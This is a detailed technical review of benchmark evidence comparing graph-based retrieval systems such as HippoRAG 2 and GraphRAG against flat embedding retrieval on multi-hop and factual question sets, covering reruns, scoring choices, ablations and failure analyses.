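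HippoRAG 2 beat the flat NV-Embed-v2 index on every dataset. Its lead was 9.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 2.9 on MuSiQue and 1.4 on Natural Questions. On PopQA, HotpotQA and NarrativeQA, the lead was half a point or less, and a different sample of questions could easily erase it. The 3.1-point lead on LV-Eval is also weak evidence, because HippoRAG 2 matched the reference answer exactly on only 12 of the 124 questions, compared with 9 for the flat index.

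Averaged over all 5,417 questions, F1 rose from 57.0 to 59.8, and nearly two thirds of that rise came from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The original HippoRAG had already scored 71.8 on that dataset, so the redesign's achievement was removing the losses on the others.

The small gains have different causes. On HotpotQA, flat retrieval already found 94.5% of the needed passages, so there was almost no room for improvement. On PopQA, seven of the systems tested, including much weaker embedding models, had F1 scores between 55.7 and 56.3, so better passage ranking apparently made no difference to the language model's answers.

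### Seven points of recall, four points of F1

The paper's abstract reports a 7% improvement on "associative memory tasks", its term for multi-hop questions. That figure matches the average rise in recall@5, which was 5.0 points on MuSiQue, 13.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.8 on HotpotQA. F1 over the four multi-hop sets rose by about 4 points, which is a better guide to how many more questions a system will answer correctly.

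On MuSiQue, for instance, Llama could answer some questions from memory, and many of the others needed a passage that was still missing.

The developers examined 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 had missed at least one needed passage. Three quarters of these questions needed three or four hops. In 18 cases, the filter had rejected every triple, so the system fell back on flat retrieval. In half of the cases, at least half of the seed phrases appeared in the right passages, but the walk did not rank all of those passages in the top five.

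HippoRAG 2 also raised recall@5 on MuSiQue with the two other large embedding models, by 5.2 and 5.6 points. When the developers repeated the answer test with GPT-4o-mini in place of Llama, HippoRAG 2 raised F1 by 3.3 points on MuSiQue and 8.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. F1 rose by only 0.1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and fell by 0.1 on PopQA.

### Why 2WikiMultiHopQA suits an entity graph

Ho and colleagues generated the dataset's bridge questions with a program. It might start from the film *La La Land*, follow one Wikidata triple to the film's distributor, Summit Entertainment, and another to the company's founder, Bernd Eichinger. A template then turns the chain into a question about who founded the company that distributed the film. Each passage is the summary of one entity's Wikipedia article, and the program keeps the question only if the film's passage mentions the company and the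 company's passage contains the answer.

These rules guarantee that the missing link is a proper name, that the name appears in the first passage, and that another passage is about the thing it names. A language model that extracts triples from the first passage has a good chance of recording the edge the question requires. Ordinary document collections don't guarantee any of this. A company memo may mention "our main supplier" without naming it, and the supplier's details may be scattered through contracts that each cover ten firms.

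About 70% of the full dataset's questions depend on an entity they don't mention. One type of question is which of two films has the director who was born first. Answering it takes four passages, two about the films and two about the directors. The question mentions only the films, but a single graph search can reach both directors from them.

The 9.5-point gain is therefore a fair estimate for encyclopedia-like text in which each entry covers one named thing, but the 2.9-point gain on MuSiQue is a better estimate for most other collections.

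### Who configured the competitors

The developers tuned HippoRAG 2 on 100 training questions from MuSiQue and used the same 100 to tune how GraphRAG and LightRAG answer questions. They left the indexing settings and prompts of GraphRAG and LightRAG at their defaults. Many comparisons are less careful, but this one still favors HippoRAG 2 because its developers had spent months making design choices that suit these tests.

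The prompt for HippoRAG 2's filter shows how easily a method can pick up the style of its test. Six of the prompt's seven worked examples resemble 2WikiMultiHopQA's templates, such as "When did the director of film S.O.B. (Film) die?" This probably did little to inflate the result on that dataset, where recall was almost the same without the filter.

The test setup may have put GraphRAG at a disadvantage. HippoRAG's developers ran it only in local search mode, then had a model rephrase its answers with HippoRAG 2's prompt so that long answers would not lose F1 points. GraphRAG's prompts also seem to have worked poorly with Llama. When GPT-4o-mini was used instead, GraphRAG's F1 on Natural Questions rose from 46.9 to 55.5, and its deficit against the flat index shrank from 15 points to 4.4. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than the flat index, 61.0 to 60.8.

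Because GraphRAG has dozens of settings to get wrong and a flat index has few, the developers' figures are stronger evidence about HippoRAG 2's lead over NV-Embed-v2 than about how far GraphRAG trails either of them.

### Two reruns by rival developers

Researchers who propose a new retrieval method usually rerun HippoRAG 2 as a competitor, and they have no reason to favor it. *Read the Route*, which proposes another graph method, repeats the test on the same passages with Qwen3.5-27B as the language model. HippoRAG 2's recall@5 was within 0.6 points of the published figures on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and 3 points above the published figure on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave every graph system a newer embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and compared them with a flat index that used the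 same model. The table gives HippoRAG 2's lead in F1 over the flat index in each test.

| Test | Embedding model | Reader | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues | NV-Embed-v2 | Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues | NV-Embed-v2 | GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| *Read the Route* | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen3.5-27B | 6.6 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
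| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 1.7 |

HippoRAG 2 scores higher than flat retrieval in every cell, so its advantage is not an artifact of its developers' own set-up, but the size of that advantage is much less stable. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the newer embedding model and Llama as reader, the flat index reached an F1 of 64.5, against 65.2 for HippoRAG 2, and found slightly more of the needed passages in its first ten results. Most of the graph's largest gain disappeared in that pairing. That gain returned when Qwen2.5-72B built the graph and read the passages, partly because the new graph found more of the needed passages and partly because Qwen did much worse than Llama with the flat index's results.

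## Independent comparisons on factual questions

Researchers who propose a retrieval method choose tests and settings with their own system in mind. Three larger comparisons come from groups that built neither GraphRAG nor HippoRAG. Han and colleagues gave every system the same 256-token passages, embedding model and reader. Xiang and colleagues wrote a new set of questions, GraphRAG-Bench, and ran each system with its default settings. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework*, rewrote twelve retrieval methods in one code base. Their set-ups differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

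| | Han and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MultiHop-RAG, NovelQA | GraphRAG-Bench | Six sets, including PopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MultiHop-RAG |
| What the flat index gives the reader | 10 passages of 256 tokens | 5 passages of 256 tokens | 4 passages, of 1,200 tokens unless the dataset comes already split |
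| Embedding model | text-embedding-ada-002 | bge-large-en-v1.5 | BGE-M3 |
| Model that builds the graph | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-8B |
| Main reader | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-8B |
| Score | F1 or accuracy | Model-graded accuracy | Whether the answer contains the reference |

### Single-fact questions

With the smaller Llama reader, Han and colleagues report these F1 scores:

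| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Extracted triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| Extracted triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 |

In Han and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, flat retrieval came first and HippoRAG 2 trailed it by almost four points. HippoRAG 2's developers had reported a lead of 1.4 points on the same dataset. But Han and colleagues built a separate index for each document, so a system only had to find the right part of one document, whereas the developers searched 9,633 passages from many articles. Flat retrieval's ten passages contained the answer for 86.7% of the questions, so a graph had little to add.

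The last two rows come from a simpler graph method, which matches the entities in a question to a graph and gives the reader the triples around them. Only 65.5% of the answers to Natural Questions appeared in the graph as entities, so the triples often could not supply the answer. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in three other methods that rely on the graph alone, which scored between 2.7 and 11.4 on MuSiQue, against 17.2 for flat retrieval. Both results support giving the reader original passages, as HippoRAG does.

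Xiang and colleagues based GraphRAG-Bench on American clinical guidelines on cancer and little-known novels from before the twentieth century. They chose the novels because language models are unlikely to have memorized them. The 4,076 questions have four levels of difficulty. Fact retrieval questions ask for a single fact, such as the region of France where Mont St. Michel is, and complex reasoning questions require combining several facts. The top two levels ask for summaries and for creative writing based on the text.

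The accuracy score on this benchmark is not the share of questions answered correctly. It combines two measures:

$$\text{accuracy}=0.75\times\text{factual correctness}+0.25\times\text{semantic similarity}$$

Factual correctness is an F1-like score over the statements in the answer instead of its words, and semantic similarity compares the embeddings of the answer and the reference. An answer that is entirely wrong but worded like the reference, with a similarity of 0.9, would still get 22.5 points out of 100. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the scores on the two factual levels were:

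| | Fact retrieval, novels | Fact retrieval, medical | Complex reasoning, novels | Complex reasoning, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval | 58.8 | 63.7 | 41.4 | 57.6 |
| Flat retrieval with reranking | 60.9 | 64.7 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 66.3 | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| HippoRAG | 52.9 | 56.1 | 38.5 | 55.9 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| RAPTOR | 49.3 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 53.2 |
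| GraphRAG, local search | 49.3 | 38.6 | 50.9 | 47.0 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 36.9 | 16.4 | 43.2 | 15.6 |

On fact retrieval, HippoRAG 2 scored 0.8 points lower than reranked flat retrieval on the novels and 1.6 points higher on the guidelines. GraphRAG's local search scored far lower on both.

Results were similar on PopQA, the set of simple questions about obscure subjects. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, flat retrieval answered 60.8% correctly, the original HippoRAG 59.9% and GraphRAG's local search 45.5%. The reader model answered 28.6% correctly without retrieval. RAPTOR, which has a tree of summaries but no entities, scored highest at 62.5%. In *WildGraphBench* (2026), HippoRAG 2 was the only graph system to beat flat retrieval on single-fact questions, scoring 71.5 against 66.9, and plain BM25 beat several of the other graph systems.

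HippoRAG 2 scores within four or five points of flat retrieval on single-fact questions, which is little benefit for the work of building a graph. GraphRAG's local search scored two to 26 points below flat retrieval.

GraphRAG is often reported to be 13.4% less accurate than flat retrieval on Natural Questions. Xiang and colleagues, for example, attribute this finding to Han and colleagues. In Han and colleagues' tables, local search trails flat retrieval by 1.8 F1 points with the smaller reader and 2.7 with the larger one, while global search trails by 10.3 and 13.1. With the larger reader, flat retrieval scored 74.55 in precision and global search 61.15, a gap of exactly 13.4 points. If the 13.4% figure comes from there, it describes global search, which Microsoft designed for questions about a whole collection, and it is weak evidence of how well GraphRAG's local search answers simple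 factual questions.

Xiang and colleagues also cite a 16.6% drop on questions that need up-to-date knowledge. That figure equals the relative fall from 96.0 to 80.1 on MultiHop-RAG's unanswerable questions, which don't test up-to-date knowledge. On that dataset's questions about time, local search beat flat retrieval by 20 points.

### Questions that join several facts

The graph systems did better on HotpotQA. With the smaller reader, GraphRAG's local search beat flat retrieval by 1.7 points and HippoRAG 2 beat it by 3.0. Local search's lead shrank to 0.7 points with the larger reader. On NovelQA's multi-hop questions, local search scored 47.0% against flat retrieval's 47.3%, and on questions about small details it trailed by more than eight points.

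MultiHop-RAG, the set of questions about news articles, shows larger differences. Han and colleagues report accuracy for each type of question, here with the smaller reader:

| | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | No answer in the collection | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
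| GraphRAG, global search | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
| Extracted triples only | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 | 41.2 |

Flat retrieval was best on inference questions, and the graph's advantage came almost entirely from temporal questions, which ask about the order of events. That advantage fits GraphRAG's design, because its entity descriptions combine what many articles report about the same company or person, and so may put two events side by side.

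But GraphRAG also gave the reader far more text. Local search supplied 9,770 tokens per question on this dataset, against 3,631 for flat retrieval. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test with enough extra passages to make the lengths equal, using the larger reader:

| | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | No answer | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval, 10 passages | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
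| Flat retrieval, equal length | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |

Raising the number of passages from ten to about 27 cut GraphRAG's overall lead from 5.4 points to 0.2, and its lead on temporal questions from 23 points to five. Han and colleagues conclude that length alone cannot explain the differences between the systems. That is true of the temporal questions, but the overall scores are practically tied, and adding passages was the cheapest improvement on this dataset. A graph built by a stronger model restored some of the lead, raising local search to 75.1% with this reader.

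Across the three comparisons, graph-based retrieval had its clearest advantage on GraphRAG-Bench's complex reasoning questions. HippoRAG 2 scored 53.4 on the novels, against 42.9 for reranked flat retrieval, and 62.0 against 58.6 on the guidelines. LightRAG also beat flat retrieval on both, and GraphRAG's local search beat it on the novels.

This result is weaker than it looks because of how Xiang and colleagues wrote the questions. They had GPT-4.1 convert the texts into a graph of entities and relations, picked out chains of linked triples, and had a model write questions whose answers depended on those chains. As in 2WikiMultiHopQA, this favors graph systems, because they repeat the steps that produced the questions. One of the questions is how Hinze's agreement with Felicia relates to the perception of England's rulers. A reader of the novel might instead ask why a character changed her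 mind, and the answer might not be in any triple.

However, the novels are ordinary prose, unlike the encyclopedia summaries behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the 10-point lead is evidence that graph retrieval can work on text that doesn't devote one passage to each entity.

Retrieving more evidence did not always produce better answers. On complex reasoning questions about the novels, the original HippoRAG retrieved 87.9% of the required evidence, compared with 64.5% for reranked flat retrieval, but its answers scored lower, at 38.5 against 42.9. It used 1,200-token passages, and a much smaller share of the text it retrieved was relevant. HippoRAG 2 retrieved only 69.8% of the evidence, but with little irrelevant text, and its answers scored far higher.

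On MuSiQue, the dataset built most carefully to prevent shortcuts, the graph systems tested by Zhou and colleagues did no better than flat retrieval. Flat retrieval answered 17.2% of questions correctly, the original HippoRAG 17.0%, GraphRAG's local search 12.5% and LightRAG 11.0%. RAPTOR again came first, at 24.1%. Zhou and colleagues did not test HippoRAG 2, so this result does not contradict the gain of 2.9 F1 points that its developers reported. On MultiHop-RAG, Zhou and colleagues found that local search scored 55.4% and flat retrieval 50.6%, which agrees with Han and colleagues' results.

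*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026), which compares the two approaches in a single search and inside searching agents, reports a much larger advantage for graph-based retrieval. With a single search, graph-based retrieval gained 0.47 on average on general questions and 27.23 on multi-hop ones. The first gain fits the other studies. The second is more than twice the largest gain reported in the previous section for HippoRAG 2 over a strong embedding model, so the cause is more likely a weak flat baseline than an exceptionally good graph.

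### Questions the documents cannot answer

MultiHop-RAG includes 301 unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is that the information is insufficient. With the smaller reader, flat retrieval got 289 of them right and GraphRAG's local search got 241. Global search got 58 right and gave unsupported answers to the other 243.

With the larger reader, global search fell from 19.3% to 14.0%, although local search rose from 80.1% to 88.7%, nearly level with flat retrieval's 91.4%. The summaries are therefore a more likely cause of global search's low score than the reader. A summary of a large community mentions many things related to a question but omits the details that would show whether the answer is there. When a flat index returns ten passages that don't contain the answer, the reader can much more easily notice that it is missing. Han and colleagues also blame the loss of detail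 in high-level summaries.

A high score on these questions is easy to get by refusing too often. The method that gave the reader only triples scored 98.7%, the best of all, and had among the worst scores on everything else. With the smaller reader, the methods that did best on unanswerable questions mostly did worst on temporal ones, and global search was at the opposite extreme on both. Part of global search's strength on temporal questions may therefore be its readiness to answer whatever the evidence. Leaving out the 301 unanswerable questions changes the ranking completely:

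| Smaller reader | All 2,556 questions | The 2,255 with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat retrieval | 67.0 | 63.1 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 69.0 | 67.5 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 64.4 | 70.4 |

Global search moves from last place to first. A company that wants suggestions for a human to check might accept that tradeoff, but a hospital or law firm probably would not. Most benchmarks don't distinguish between the two because all their questions have answers.

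### Using both kinds of retrieval

The two systems fail on partly different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, with the smaller reader, only GraphRAG's local search was correct on 13.6% of questions, and only flat retrieval was correct on 11.6%. Always choosing the better system for each question would give 80.6% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for local search alone.

Han and colleagues tried two ways of capturing some of that gain. Selection uses a language model to decide whether a question asks for a fact or requires reasoning, then sends factual questions to flat retrieval and reasoning questions to GraphRAG. Integration runs both searches for every question and gives the reader model all the evidence. On MultiHop-RAG with the larger reader model, selection improved on the best single system by 1.1% and integration by 6.4%.

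Selection gains little because a question's type is a poor predictor of which system will answer it correctly. For example, flat retrieval does better on inference questions, although they require reasoning. Even a program given each question's type in the dataset, which sent the question to the system that did better on that type, would reach only 72.6% with the smaller reader. No real program could do this, because it cannot determine in advance that a question has no answer.

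Integration's gain may come from facts in the graph that flat retrieval missed, or simply from giving the reader more text. On this dataset the two searches together return about 13,400 tokens, and flat retrieval alone gained 5.2 points when its budget rose from 3,631 tokens to match GraphRAG's. Comparing integration with flat retrieval given 13,400 tokens would separate the two explanations.

Zhou and colleagues arrived at a similar design by breaking the twelve methods into 19 basic search operations and recombining them. Their best combination for multi-hop questions finds entities and relationships as GraphRAG's local search does, then adds the community summaries and original passages whose embeddings are closest to the question. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 59.7% on MultiHop-RAG, compared with 50.6% for flat retrieval and 55.4% for local search. On MuSiQue it scored 26.9%, compared with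 17.2% for flat retrieval and 12.5% for local search. The increase on MuSiQue is the largest that any entity graph achieved in their tests, and the system also runs an ordinary vector search. HippoRAG 2 takes the same approach, since every passage is a seed in its graph.

### Why the studies disagree

LightRAG's results vary widely between studies. In tests by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, it averaged an F1 of 6.6, and on PopQA it scored 2.4, while the reader scored 32.5 without any documents. On GraphRAG-Bench, it was within about two points of reranked flat retrieval on single facts and beat it on complex reasoning. The results of Zhou and colleagues fell in between. LightRAG scored 41.2% on PopQA, well above the 28.6% that the reader scored without documents but far below flat retrieval.

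Answer format could account for most of that collapse, because F1 penalizes long answers. If the reference answer has two words and a system writes a correct 60-word paragraph that includes both, precision is 2/60 and recall is 1, so F1 is 6.5 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference, so the same paragraph would get full marks. Their rule can be too lenient, since an answer that names three cities gets credit if one of them is right. Xiang and colleagues' method falls between the two. They grade individual statements, so a long answer gains credit for a correct statement and loses some for each wrong one.

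Format can't be the whole explanation, though. In *RAGU* (2026), which introduces another graph system and also uses GraphRAG-Bench's medical questions, LightRAG had the lowest score at every level of difficulty. HippoRAG 2 scored 72.4 on fact retrieval in that test, six points higher than in Xiang and colleagues' test, so differences in setup alone can change a score by several points.

The result of a close comparison often depends on the strength of the flat index. On the novels' single-fact questions, HippoRAG 2 beat flat retrieval by 1.4 points without a reranker and lost by 0.8 points with one. A reranker is a standard component that needs no graph, so a study that omits it can find that the graph method wins on the same data. The embedding model matters in the same way, as the developers' switch from ColBERTv2 to NV-Embed-v2 showed. None of the three independent comparisons used an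 embedding model as large as NV-Embed-v2 in its main tests, so their flat baselines were weaker than the best one HippoRAG 2's developers tested against.

**Passage length** affects flat retrieval more than HippoRAG. Zhou and colleagues joined HotpotQA's passages and split the text again at different lengths. When the length rose from 600 tokens to 2,400, flat retrieval's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 27.6%, while HippoRAG's fell only from 50.8% to 45.6%. The gap between the two systems therefore depends heavily on a setting that many papers mention only in an appendix. In flat retrieval, one embedding has to represent a whole passage, so a long passage about several subjects doesn't closely match a question about any one of them. HippoRAG avoids this problem by searching for individual phrases.

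**Search mode** accounts for many of GraphRAG's worst results. Global search scored 12 points below local search on single facts from the novels and 22 points below it on the guidelines. Global search was not built for factual questions, and a GraphRAG score is hard to interpret if the study doesn't name the search mode.

**The language model** both builds the graph and reads the results in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, and changing it reversed the ranking. These are accuracies on MultiHop-RAG:

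| Model | No retrieval | Flat retrieval | HippoRAG | HippoRAG's lead over flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.0 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.1 | 56.3 | 48.1 | −8.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.5 | 59.3 | 67.7 | 8.4 |

With GPT-4o-mini, flat retrieval was no better than no retrieval, which suggests that four passages rarely contained what these questions needed or that the model could guess many of the answers. HippoRAG's gain with the same model was the largest in the table, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to better extraction of entities from the documents and the questions. A weak extraction model may also explain why GraphRAG's local search scored 33.1% on HotpotQA in their tests, less than the 35.5% that the reader scored with no documents. Han and colleagues, who built their graph with GPT-4o-mini, found that local search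 did slightly better than flat retrieval on the same dataset.

Even when the graph stays the same, the results depend on the reader, the model that answers from the retrieved text. Xiang and colleagues built one HippoRAG 2 index for the medical guidelines and gave its results to three sizes of Qwen2.5. On single facts, HippoRAG 2 led flat retrieval by 1.5 points with the smallest model (three billion parameters) and by more than eight points with the two larger ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the lead was 1.6 points. In these results, a stronger reader does not consistently favor either method.

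Scores also vary enough by chance to affect these comparisons. Xiang and colleagues report HippoRAG 2's medical scores with Qwen2.5-14B twice, with 64.5 and 66.0 on single facts and 64.1 and 62.6 on complex reasoning. They generated answers with some randomness and possibly used a different graph in one of the tests. HippoRAG 2's 0.8-point loss and 1.6-point win on single facts are therefore small enough to count as ties.

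The ranking of retrieval methods can reverse from one document collection to another. *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026) compares a new method with GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2, RAPTOR and flat retrieval, averaging results over five rounds of grading. On most datasets, flat retrieval was the new method's main competitor and ranked above the established graph-based systems, but it ranked below them on COVID-QA and eManual.

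The size of the collection may also be a cause, but the best-known evidence for this is faulty. Xiang and colleagues conclude that flat retrieval degrades sharply as a collection grows, because its complex reasoning score falls from 58.6 on 56,000 tokens of novels to 43.2 on 1.1 million, while HippoRAG 2 stays steady. But all four flat retrieval scores listed for the smallest collection are identical to the scores for the medical guidelines, which is almost certainly a copying error. Flat retrieval's main result on the novels was 42.9. If that replaces 58.6, flat retrieval doesn't decline at all, and HippoRAG 2 leads by about ten points or more at every size.

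### Which models these results cover

The main results in all three comparisons use Llama 3 and 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 as readers, all released in 2024. The newest reader in any factual test described so far is Qwen3.5-27B, which *Read the Route* used to rerun HippoRAG 2. No leading commercial model from 2026 appears in these comparisons.

Newer models could move the results in either direction. They know more facts without documents and handle long inputs better, which favors a flat index that returns many passages. They also extract triples more accurately, which helps graph-based retrieval, as HippoRAG's jump with GPT-4o-mini suggests.

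## Experiments that isolate the graph's contribution

Comparing HippoRAG 2 with a flat index shows whether the whole system gives better answers, but any gain could come from the triples, the filter, the links between passages or the graph search that HippoRAG 2 adds. An ablation tests these parts separately. Researchers remove one part or replace it with something simpler, keep everything else the same, and measure how far the score falls.

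How much performance falls when a part is removed depends on what else the system contains. If two parts do the same job, removing either may barely lower performance, although removing both would lower it a lot. Developers also tune a system with all its parts in place, so the reduced version runs on settings chosen for the full system. A large fall therefore shows that the system depends on the part, but not that a simpler system would do worse, so the tables below include the flat index.

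### Replacing the graph search

The 2024 HippoRAG paper tested two simpler alternatives to Personalized PageRank, keeping the graph and the seed nodes the same. One scored only the seeds, so a passage could rank only if it contained a phrase that matched the question. The other also gave a little weight to the seeds' immediate neighbours. Separate tests removed the specificity weights and the synonym edges.

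| Recall@5 | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| Seed nodes only | 41.0 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 56.2 |
| Seed nodes and neighbours | 38.5 | 74.7 | 64.5 | 59.2 |
| No specificity weights | 50.2 | 88.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| No synonym edges | 50.2 | 85.6 | 75.7 | 70.5 |
| Flat index, ColBERTv2 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 79.3 | 65.6 |

When HippoRAG matched names without the graph walk, its average recall fell by 16.7 points, to well below that of ColBERTv2's flat index. HippoRAG's whole advantage over ColBERTv2 therefore came from the graph walk.

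Adding the neighbours without PageRank gained 13 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the missing link is usually a named neighbour of the entity in the question, but lost 2.5 points on MuSiQue. This method weights every neighbour equally, whereas PageRank gives more weight to nodes reached by several routes. The developers tried only one small neighbour weight, though, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap with PageRank.

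Removing the synonym edges lowered performance on MuSiQue by only 1.7 points, although they outnumbered the triples in that graph by almost two to one.

### Removing HippoRAG 2's additions

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the three changes HippoRAG 2 made to the original design: matching the question to triples, filtering those triples, and adding the passages to the graph as nodes.

| Recall@5 | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
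|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 87.1 |
| No filter | 73.0 | 90.7 | 95.4 | 86.4 |
| No passage nodes | 63.7 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 81.0 |
| Question's entities matched to phrases | 53.8 | 91.2 | 78.8 | 74.6 |
| Whole question matched to phrases | 44.9 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 59.6 |
| Flat index, NV-Embed-v2 | 69.7 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 80.2 |

Matching the question to triples matters most. The version that matches entities, as the original HippoRAG did, also ran without the filter, so it should be compared with the version that matches triples without the filter, which scored 86.4. It scored 11.8 points lower.

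Removing the passage nodes lowered recall by 6.1 points and left the system below the flat index on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, so HippoRAG 2's lead on those two datasets depends on the passage similarities that flat retrieval also uses. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, recall stayed between 90.3 and 91.2 in every version except the one that matched the whole question to phrases, so HippoRAG 2's gain there comes from the phrase graph it kept from the original HippoRAG.

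The filter added only 0.7 points and required one model call per question. The weight of the passage nodes mattered less than their presence. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 changed recall by at most 2.6 points on MuSiQue and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

These tests don't include a version that keeps the matched triples and the passage scores but skips the walk. In the Erik Hort example, the matched triple had already made "Montebello" a seed, and the walk had only one step left. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the five-point lead on MuSiQue comes from finding the right triple and how much from the graph search that follows.

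### Where HippoRAG 2 lost the passages

The developers also sorted the 100 HippoRAG 2 failures described earlier by stage. The categories overlap, so the counts don't add up to 100.

| Stage | What went wrong | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Triple matching | No phrase in the five closest triples came from a needed passage | 7 |
| Filter | No phrase from a needed passage was left after filtering | 26 |
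| Filter | No triples at all were left | 18 |
| Graph construction | No phrase from a needed passage lay within one step of the matched nodes | 2 |
| Graph search | At least half of the seed phrases were in needed passages, but the ranking still missed one | 50 |

The filter can only remove triples, so the seven questions that started with no useful phrase must be among the 26 that ended with none. In the other 19, the filter removed every useful phrase. One of these 19 asks for the location of the district where the man who wanted to reform Bernhard Lichtenberg's religion preached a sermon on Marian devotion. The five closest triples were all about Lichtenberg, a Catholic priest, and every phrase in them appeared in a needed passage. The filter rejected all five, probably because none seemed related to a district. HippoRAG 2 then fell back on flat retrieval and found three of the four needed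 passages, missing the one on Wittenberg.

Removing the filter still lowered average recall slightly, so the filter helps on other questions at least as much as it hurts on these. Keeping the first link of a long chain would improve the filter.

Graph construction appears to cause few of the errors, but the test for it was lenient. A question passed if a single phrase from any needed passage lay near the matched nodes, even if a later link in the chain was missing. The graph search accounts for the most errors. For a question about the grandmother of Philippe, Duke of Orléans, the search started from the right name and returned passages on other royals, including Philip III of Spain and Anna of Lorraine, but missed the passage on Leonora Dori, a courtier of the grandmother, Marie de' Medici. The walk ignores relation labels, so it doesn't favor a duke's grandmother over his other relatives.

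### How much of the text reaches the graph

Han and colleagues built graphs for their simple triple method, but only about two thirds of the answers to HotpotQA and Natural Questions appeared in them as entities. The search missed more of the answers, so the retrieved triples contained the answer for 39.2% of HotpotQA questions and 32.2% of Natural Questions. The ten passages returned by flat retrieval contained it for more than 86% of the questions in both datasets.

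Such losses do less harm to HippoRAG, which uses its triples only to find passages, and any reasonably strong model seems to be good enough to extract them. In the 2024 tests, replacing GPT-3.5 with REBEL, a specialized extraction model that found about half as many triples, lowered average recall@5 from 72.9 to 58.4. Llama-3.1-8B reached 67.8 and the 70B version 72.5. For HippoRAG 2, changing from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-4o-mini produced a graph of MuSiQue with 19% more phrases and 11% fewer extracted links, but average recall@5 on the three multi-hop sets fell by less than half a point.

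GraphRAG is more sensitive, because its reader works partly from what the extraction model wrote. Han and colleagues built the graph for MultiHop-RAG twice and kept the local search and the reader the same:

| Accuracy | Flat retrieval, no graph | Graph by GPT-4o-mini | Graph by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all questions | 65.8 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comparison | 56.3 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
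| Llama 3.1 70B, temporal | 25.7 | 49.1 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no answer in the collection | 91.4 | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all questions | 67.0 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no answer in the collection | 96.0 | 80.1 | 70.4 |

With the larger reader, flat retrieval matched the GPT-4o-mini graph when given as much text. The GPT-4o graph scored four points higher than both, which is the best evidence in these experiments that GraphRAG's graph itself can improve answers. It is not conclusive, because GPT-4o may also write longer descriptions, and Han and colleagues matched text length only for the GPT-4o-mini graph.

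With the better graph, the smaller reader gained about one point of accuracy on the answerable questions but gave unsupported answers to 29 more of the 301 unanswerable ones, so it did no better overall. The larger reader gave unsupported answers to 23 more of the unanswerable questions. A richer graph gives a model more related material that can lead it to a wrong answer.

Several papers from 2026 test damaged or improved graphs. *A2RAG* (2026) deleted nodes and edges at random and measured recall@5 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Recall fell sharply when search was confined to the graph, while a version that used PageRank to return to the source passages held up better and stayed ahead of text-only search. Random deletion is probably less harmful than real extraction errors, which tend to omit the same kinds of fact. GPT-3.5 often omitted dates, for example. In a small test by HippoRAG's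 developers, it recovered 66% of the reference triples from the ten shortest passages but only 49% from the ten longest.

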